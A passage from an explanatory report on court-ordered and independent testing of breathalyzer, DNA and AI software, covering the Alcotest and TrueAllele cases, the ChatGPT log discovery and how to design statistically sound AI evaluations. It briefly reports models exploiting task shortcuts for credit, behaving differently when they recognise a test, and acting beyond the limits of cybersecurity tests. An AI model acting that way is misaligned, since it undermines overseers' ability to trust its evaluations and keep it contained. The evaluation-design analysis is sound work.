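The defendants' firm, Base One, reported 19,400 potential errors and recommended that the police stop using the machine until someone had reviewed the software against proper standards. Draeger's firm, SysTest, agreed that the code followed no defined standard but found no sign that anyone had meant to falsify results. Both accounts come from the defence lawyers' *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code*, in which they complain that SysTest looked only for malicious code.

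The count of 19,400 potential errors does not show whether any driver got a wrong result. Base One had used an automatic checker that flags minor problems as well as serious ones. The defence summary wrongly said that the machine gave the most weight to the first infrared reading. The machine averaged the first two readings, then averaged the result with the third, and so on, so with four readings the last counts for half and the first for an eighth. The court approved of this because the last air a person breathes out comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

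Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, identified the most serious fault. If the first two breaths gave results too far apart, the police took a third. That produced six readings, but the program had room for only four. It could omit the second fuel-cell reading, and if that was the lowest valid one, the machine reported the next lowest. A driver whose correct result was 0.07 could therefore be recorded at 0.08 and convicted. Draeger's programmer admitted the mistake and supplied a formula for correcting old results. He also revealed that the machine sometimes raised its fuel-cell readings to compensate for the cell's age, which neither side's outside experts had noticed.

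#### What the court ordered

In March 2008 the court held that the Alcotest was reliable enough to use as evidence, on certain conditions, and let the delayed prosecutions go ahead. Justice Hoens (2008), in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, dealt with four main complaints about the code:

| Complaint | Could it produce a wrong result? | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Error after a third breath | Yes | Correct the software and recalculate every earlier result based on three breaths |
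| Adjustment for an ageing fuel cell | No, the court found the method sound | Recalibrate every six months instead of every year |
| Averaging that favours later readings | No, the court found the method sound | None |
| Disabled detection of catastrophic errors | No credible evidence that it could | Switch the detection back on |

The court also ordered the state to lock the software so that only Draeger could change it, to have the machine print the software version on every report, and to give lawyers and the public detailed notice of changes. Draeger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training on the machine.

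The usual test of a breath machine is to give it samples with a known amount of alcohol. That test would probably have missed the third-breath error, because the machine measured each breath correctly and went wrong only in choosing which result to report. Reading the code, however, could not show that the infrared sensor worked. Hoens found it a strong argument that a machine that keeps getting known samples right needs no further explanation, but thought the defendants' constitutional rights justified the extra review. The review was worth doing because it uncovered an error that could have convicted innocent people. But the court was too confident that it had revealed the code's errors, since the two firms that read the code had both missed the fuel-cell adjustment.

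Five years later, lawyers for 20 people charged with drunk driving said the state had not revised the software as ordered. The court rejected their challenge and again called the machine reliable, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). *Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, a report from Seton Hall's law school, found that Draeger would not sell the machine for independent testing and that its contract barred reverse engineering.

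In 2018 the court dealt with a problem that no review of the code could have found, because the fault was in how the police maintained the machines. An opinion published by New Jersey Courts describes a special master's finding that results were unreliable if nobody had checked the temperature of the calibration solutions with a properly certified thermometer.

### DNA-matching software

A swab from a gun may carry the DNA of several people. Programs such as TrueAllele, made by Cybergenetics, estimate how much more likely the observed mixture is if it includes the suspect's DNA than if it doesn't. The estimate depends on the program's assumptions, so a jury can't check it by looking at the sample.

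Prosecutors in Hudson County, New Jersey, wanted to use results from TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, against Corey Pickett. Pickett asked for the source code, but the developer, Cybergenetics, objected that it was a trade secret, and the trial judge refused his request. An appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. Judge Fasciale wrote that "fundamental due process and fairness demand access", as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. The court relied on supporting briefs, including one from New Jersey's attorney general, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021).

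Courts elsewhere had mostly protected the code, many of them relying on a Pennsylvania court's remark that scientists can validate a program without seeing its source code. According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*, the New Jersey judges thought later courts had repeated this remark without examining it and had built a "house of cards". The judges required a defendant to show a particular need for the code, then weighed that need against the company's interest in secrecy. They also required a protective order with "teeth", such as suspension of a professional licence or prosecution for criminal contempt. Such penalties are a good answer to the trade-secret argument because an expert who leaked the code would risk his career. Without access to the code, a defendant may go to prison because of an error nobody looked for.

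The ruling let Pickett's expert examine TrueAllele's code before the hearing on whether the jury could see its results, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The court did not decide whether TrueAllele was accurate.

In 2016, a federal judge in New York ordered the city's crime laboratory to show a defence expert the code of its own DNA program. The expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without alerting the user. The laboratory stood by its results. A protective order kept the code from the public until October 2017, when the judge lifted it at the request of the news organisation ProPublica.

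### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models without permission, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The Times had already run its own test, in which it gave a model the opening of an article and got back long passages of the rest. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and that ordinary people do not use ChatGPT this way. OpenAI had tens of billions of records of real conversations, which could help settle that dispute.

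Some logs were already gone. In a May 2025 order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) noted that the publishers had complained in January that OpenAI was deleting logs, and she told the company to preserve those it would otherwise have deleted.

The publishers asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", and the publishers accepted. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI instead proposed in October 2025 to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

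#### The terms and OpenAI's objections

In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the sample as consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding deleted chats, temporary chats and those of Enterprise customers. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first. An existing protective order covered the logs, and some of the material was for "attorneys' eyes only", according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

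OpenAI objected that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported. It also argued that most of the conversations were unrelated to the case. Wang replied that even those conversations were relevant to OpenAI's "fair use" defence, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT competes with the original works. She refused to pause her orders while OpenAI appealed, and ordered it to give the same logs to the authors too, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

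District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought the small sample, the removal of identities and the protective order were enough to protect them. He also rejected a comparison with secretly recorded phone calls, because users had chosen to send their words to OpenAI.

The judges were right not to let OpenAI choose which logs to produce. A company searching its own records for evidence against itself can miss some by picking narrow search terms, and the other side has no way to know. The privacy objection was stronger, because people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and marriages, and a conversation can identify someone without containing a name.

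Wang refused to make the Times produce material from its internal AI tools, because it had little to do with the case and reviewing its roughly 80,000 entries would take over 1,300 hours. But in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The earlier logs matter because those recorded after the filter was installed can make copying look rarer than it was.

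#### What the logs showed

OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI said the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. This supports OpenAI's claim that copying is rare, but at the same rate, 20 billion conversations would contain 24,000 cases.

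The publishers dispute whether OpenAI should be able to use the sample of 20 million conversations. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of destroying logs and of hiding for two years that it could search its data for their articles. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reported that one possible sanction would bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. In early November the parties were still waiting for Stein to rule on fair use, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

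The logs can show how often the model copied articles in conversations with real users, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But like the agent records that METR reviewed at OpenAI, they can't replace a test, which could show what the model would do if more people tried to extract articles.

### Limits of litigation

A court normally acts only after someone has been hurt. This works tolerably well for breathalyzers, because each wrong result harms one driver and the next driver can benefit from his case. It works badly for an AI model that might help somebody make a virus, because nobody has an injury to sue over before an attack, and a test afterwards would come too late for the victims.

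The scope of the case also limits what the experts may look for. In Massachusetts, 531 drivers challenged a newer Alcotest, but the court limited the hearing on its source code to "static analysis", which means examining code without running it (Massachusetts District Court's *Commonwealth v. Ananias*). Protective orders usually restrict the use of evidence to the lawsuit that produced it. The publishers' experts can search OpenAI's logs for copied articles, but they could not use the logs to study how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice.

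Findings can also stay secret. In a Washington State case, two software engineers who examined the newer Alcotest could report their findings only with some limitations, according to DUI Central. In the OpenAI case, the public can read only a redacted version of the company's October brief. A filing unsealed in September quoted the head of ChatGPT as calling OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers, according to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. Before it was unsealed, the public could not compare that remark with OpenAI's public argument that its products do not replace journalism. A judge can reduce this secrecy by requiring a public summary of the experts' methods and results, without code or personal details.

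Few outsiders can afford such a case. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies. A person charged with a crime may have a public defender with no budget for a software expert, and the drivers in New Jersey had to pay for their own review of the code.

Finally, either side may prefer to settle. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their works, which ended the case before a trial could examine the company's conduct in public. In a criminal case, prosecutors can withdraw the disputed evidence or offer a plea bargain, and keep using the same program against other defendants. A plaintiff could insist on an independent test with published results as part of a settlement, but a lawyer's duty is to the client, who may reasonably prefer a larger payment.

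## What makes a forced test informative

An agency can obey an order to test its system and learn almost nothing. Congress instructed GAO to review the Army's plans for further tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle. According to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987), the Army did not plan to fire enough rounds from some likely enemy weapons to get a statistically significant result. Its field trials included neither helicopters nor a mainly armoured enemy, and it planned to use a computer model to assess the helicopter threat. The Army could have completed all these tests without learning how the Bradley would perform against threats it might well meet.

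An AI vendor can comply with a testing order and still make the test uninformative, unless the order rules out the ways of doing so. The vendor could give testers one afternoon with a version that customers no longer use, supply the test questions itself, decide afterwards which wrong answers were serious, and keep the report confidential.

### Who picks the conditions

Whoever picks the test conditions can often decide the result, as the Army could by aiming away from the Bradley's ammunition. According to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987), an argument between the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense over whether to pick shots by hand or at random halted the second round of Bradley tests in April 1986. Even honest engineers can favour their own design without noticing, and hand-picked shots can't show how a vehicle would do overall. Statisticians at the Los Alamos laboratory concluded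 that the two sides wanted different things from the test.

An order to test an AI system should usually require two sets of cases, one drawn at random from real use and one chosen by experts, with separate results for each. The random cases give an estimate of how often the system fails its users. The experts' cases expose serious faults sooner, but they can't be used to estimate that rate. A model that fails half of the 200 hardest questions a team of doctors can think of may still answer nearly all ordinary patients correctly.

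The conditions also include the model's tools and how much computing it may use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the institute raised the model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still improving at the highest allowance. A developer that set a low allowance could therefore make a dangerous model look fairly harmless. The tester should set the allowance, and should describe the score as a minimum if it is still rising when the allowance runs out.

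### Which version goes on trial

Customers use a model together with its standing instructions, filters and tools, and a change to any of these can change the answers. The order should therefore cover the whole system as it stands on a stated date. A digital fingerprint of the model file can show that nobody has swapped the model, but not that the filters are the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors also build a statistical signature of the model's behaviour and check it against the version customers get.

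Testing before release is harder because the developer is still changing the model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks for a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and it states which versions it tested. An order could also require a short repeat of the test on the final version. The order must also specify which later changes require a new test, but Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody yet agrees on how large a change should count.

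### What access the testers get

In 2024 Stephen Casper and other researchers argued that a rigorous audit needs more than the ability to ask a model questions. Later work has tried to establish which kind of access supports which conclusion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish "black-box" access, where testers see only what goes in and comes out, from "grey-box" and "white-box" access, which open up some or all of the model's workings. For someone drafting an order, four kinds of access matter most:

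| Access | What testers can conclude | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | How often the system fails on the cases they tried, with its safeguards on | What it would do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| A version without refusals or filters | Roughly how much help the model could give if its safeguards failed | How hard the safeguards are to defeat, and whether better questions would bring out more |
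| Internal records, such as reasoning traces, past test results and incident logs | Whether a low score came from refusal or inability, and whether the developer had already seen the fault | Anything that nobody tested or recorded |
| The weights, or full control of the model on the developer's machines | Whether retraining or direct changes to the model's internal activity bring out hidden abilities | Whether some method that nobody tried would bring out more |

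The access testers need depends on what they are testing for, so more access is not always more useful. Testers checking whether a fraud model flags people who have moved house need to run thousands of ordinary queries, but have little use for the model's weights. Testers checking whether a chatbot could help someone make a virus need at least a version that does not refuse requests.

Short deadlines limit what testers can do with their access. Charnock and colleagues say that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious faults, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

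Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months with mostly black-box access would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper one would cost $1 million or more. Neither would reliably detect a company that set out to deceive its auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have some interest in a larger market, but even their higher figure is small for a frontier developer.

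### How many trials

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The number of trials rises about tenfold each time the failure becomes ten times rarer:

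| True failure rate | Chance that 100 trials show no failure | Trials needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Under 0.01 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 37 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 99 percent | 29,956 |

After 299 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. If the system answers a million people a year, it could still fail nearly 10,000 of them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight existing sets of safety tests and judged them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

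#### When the trials are not independent

These figures assume that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. AI test questions often break the second assumption. Suppose that a set of 300 questions consists of 30 problems, each worded in ten ways, and that the model always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong. The tester has only 30 independent trials, so the chance of missing a failure that affects 1 percent of problems is 74 percent, rather than the 5 percent calculated from 300 trials. Drawing each case separately and at random from real use largely avoids this error, because similar cases turn up only as often as they do in practice.

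Asking each question only once causes a different error, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a dangerous request twice, then comply the third time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that one to three attempts per question substantially understate the risk. Testers therefore need many different questions and repeated attempts at some of them, and they shouldn't count the repeats as new questions. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and more trials do not correct for that.

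#### Small tests and sharper ones

A small test can still be worth running, because one shot can expose a fault that nobody predicted. GAO noted that firing at fully loaded vehicles and aircraft had already produced several surprises. But a small test gives a very poor estimate of a rate, as it did with the radiation monitors.

Too few shots can also make comparisons inconclusive. The Army planned to compare two versions of the Bradley with 12 matched pairs of shots, and GAO calculated that the better-protected version would have to win at least ten of them for the difference to be statistically significant. A version that did better three times out of four would win that many only about 39 percent of the time. In another trial, testers planned six shots at part of an A-6 attack aircraft with fire-preventing foam and six without it. They concluded that the foam didn't work. GAO pointed out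 that there were too few shots to support that conclusion, but the results later helped persuade the Navy not to use the foam.

Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of trials. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. This attack is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If an unsafe model gave a harmful answer to one in 1,000 ordinary questions and a safe one half as often, a tester might need about 4,400 questions with no harmful answers to get equally strong evidence. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model gives no evidence when it fails. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an order should require skilled attackers as well as a long list of questions.

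Researchers can also make a rare failure more common, count it, and work back to the original rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes how to do this by adjusting the scores a model gives to each possible next word. With 2,000 runs per model, the researchers typically saw no failures, which shows only that the rate is probably below 0.15 percent. Their method can estimate lower rates, but it needs access to those scores, and the estimate depends on the calculation still holding where failures are too rare to count.

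### What counts as a failure

The tester should define what counts as a win or a loss before the first trial. Otherwise, each side can choose the definition that suits it once the results are in. In its plan for the Bradley comparison, the Army combined casualties, penetrations and damage but didn't explain how these would add up to a win or a loss. GAO warned that setting the criteria "after the fact" would damage the test's credibility.

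Scoring rules can change a result as much as the system being tested does. METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that the model had got credit for some tasks by exploiting shortcuts. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those successes. METR was right to make the correction, but if the rules had not covered cheating, a developer that wanted the higher figure could easily have argued for it.

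Many tests now use a second AI model to mark the answers, because people can't read tens of thousands of them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends checking the automatic marks against human judgments on a representative sample. It also says evaluators should record each change to their procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An order can allow such changes during a practice run on separate questions and forbid them afterwards.

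No set of scoring rules will cover every answer. The order can name two or three people who settle unclear cases without knowing how their decisions would affect the total. If many cases are unclear, the report should give the result with those cases counted each way.

### Who may publish

A developer that can veto publication will be tempted to release only good results. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, its regulator. The company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. For a compelled test, it would be better for the tester to write the summary, because the developer may have opposed the test from the start. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and put its objections on record, with arbitration if the company and the auditor can't agree.

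A public test report should leave out some details, such as usable instructions a model gave for making a nerve agent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain their methods and uncertainty but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. The public version can still give the number of trials and failures, the version tested and the access the testers had. It should also say what the developer refused to provide. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, so that a developer doesn't benefit from hiding its worst records.

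### An order for an invented system

Suppose that a state health line uses a language model to question callers about their symptoms by text message. The model sends each caller an ambulance, books a doctor or advises rest at home. Several hospital doctors report patients with heart attacks whom the model had told to rest. The vendor replies that its own tests show 99.6 percent accuracy. The legislature orders an independent test with these terms:

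| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the model fail to send an ambulance to someone who needs one? |
| Tester | The state auditor appoints and pays a university team that has no ties to the vendor. |
| Version | The vendor preserves the system in use on the date of the order, including its instructions, filters and tools, until the auditor publishes the report. |
| Access | The team gets unrestricted ordinary use, past test results and complaint logs. It does not get the weights. |
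| Cases | The team draws 630 emergencies and 1,000 non-emergencies at random from past calls, each from a different caller, and removes personal details. It reports 100 hard cases chosen by doctors separately. The vendor sees none of them in advance. |
| Failure | Three doctors decide the right response to each case before the model sees it. A missing answer to an emergency counts as a failure unless the team's own equipment caused it. |
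| Pass mark | The model may miss no more than two of the 630 emergencies, and may send ambulances to no more than 100 of the 1,000 other callers. |
| Security | The test copy cannot contact real patients or ambulances, and the team's accounts expire when the test ends. |
| Deadlines | The vendor provides access within ten working days, and the team finishes within 40 more. |
| Publication | The auditor publishes the result within 30 days of the end of the test, whatever it is. |
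| Consequence | If the model fails or the vendor withholds access, nurses take over its decisions until a corrected version passes a fresh test. |

The limit on unnecessary ambulances matters because a model that sent an ambulance to every caller would never miss an emergency. If the test left out the 1,000 other callers, that model would pass with a perfect score.

#### The vendor's objections

The vendor might first object that no system is perfect. That would be a good reason to reject a simpler rule that fails a model for a single miss in 299 emergencies, because a good model that misses only one emergency in 500 would fail about 45 percent of the time. Allowing up to two misses in 630 emergencies reduces this to about 13 percent, and a model that misses 1 percent of emergencies would still have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. The state has to pay for roughly twice as many emergency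 cases, which seems a fair price for a lower chance of rejecting a good system.

The vendor may say that it has already fixed the fault. The team should still test the old version, because patients are relying on it, but can test the new one on fresh cases at the same time. If only the new version passes, the health line can switch to it.

Trade secrets are a reasonable concern even without the weights, since the model's instructions and complaint logs may be valuable to a competitor. The team could sign a confidentiality agreement and read them on the vendor's premises. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. It lists access that continues after the work is over as a risk, which is why the order makes the accounts expire. Google supported the project,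 but these precautions are standard in computer security and do little to hinder this test.

The vendor can also fairly complain that it can't check the marking of questions it has never seen. After scoring, the team can show the vendor's doctors every failed case in confidence and let them challenge the answer. The three doctors who marked the cases should not rule on those challenges, so the auditor would need a fourth doctor. The team then retires the disclosed cases and keeps the others for the next version.

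Written cases may be unrealistic, since a frightened caller leaves things out and misunderstands questions. The team could ask trained actors to send some of the messages and check whether the model does noticeably worse with the actors. If it does, the report should present that result prominently, because actors are closer to real callers.

The vendor's strongest objection to testing a more capable model would be that the test might not stay contained. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. The health model's work does not involve attacking anything, so testing a sealed copy should be enough. In a test of hacking ability, the developer should be able to inspect the barriers beforehand and stop the run in an emergency. A developer that stopped a run would have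 to explain why in writing at once, and the tester could restart the run after fixing the problem.

Finally, a damaging report could ruin the vendor before it can reply. The auditor can give the vendor ten working days to point out factual errors and confidential information, and publish the vendor's response with the report. If the vendor misses that deadline, the auditor publishes the report anyway.
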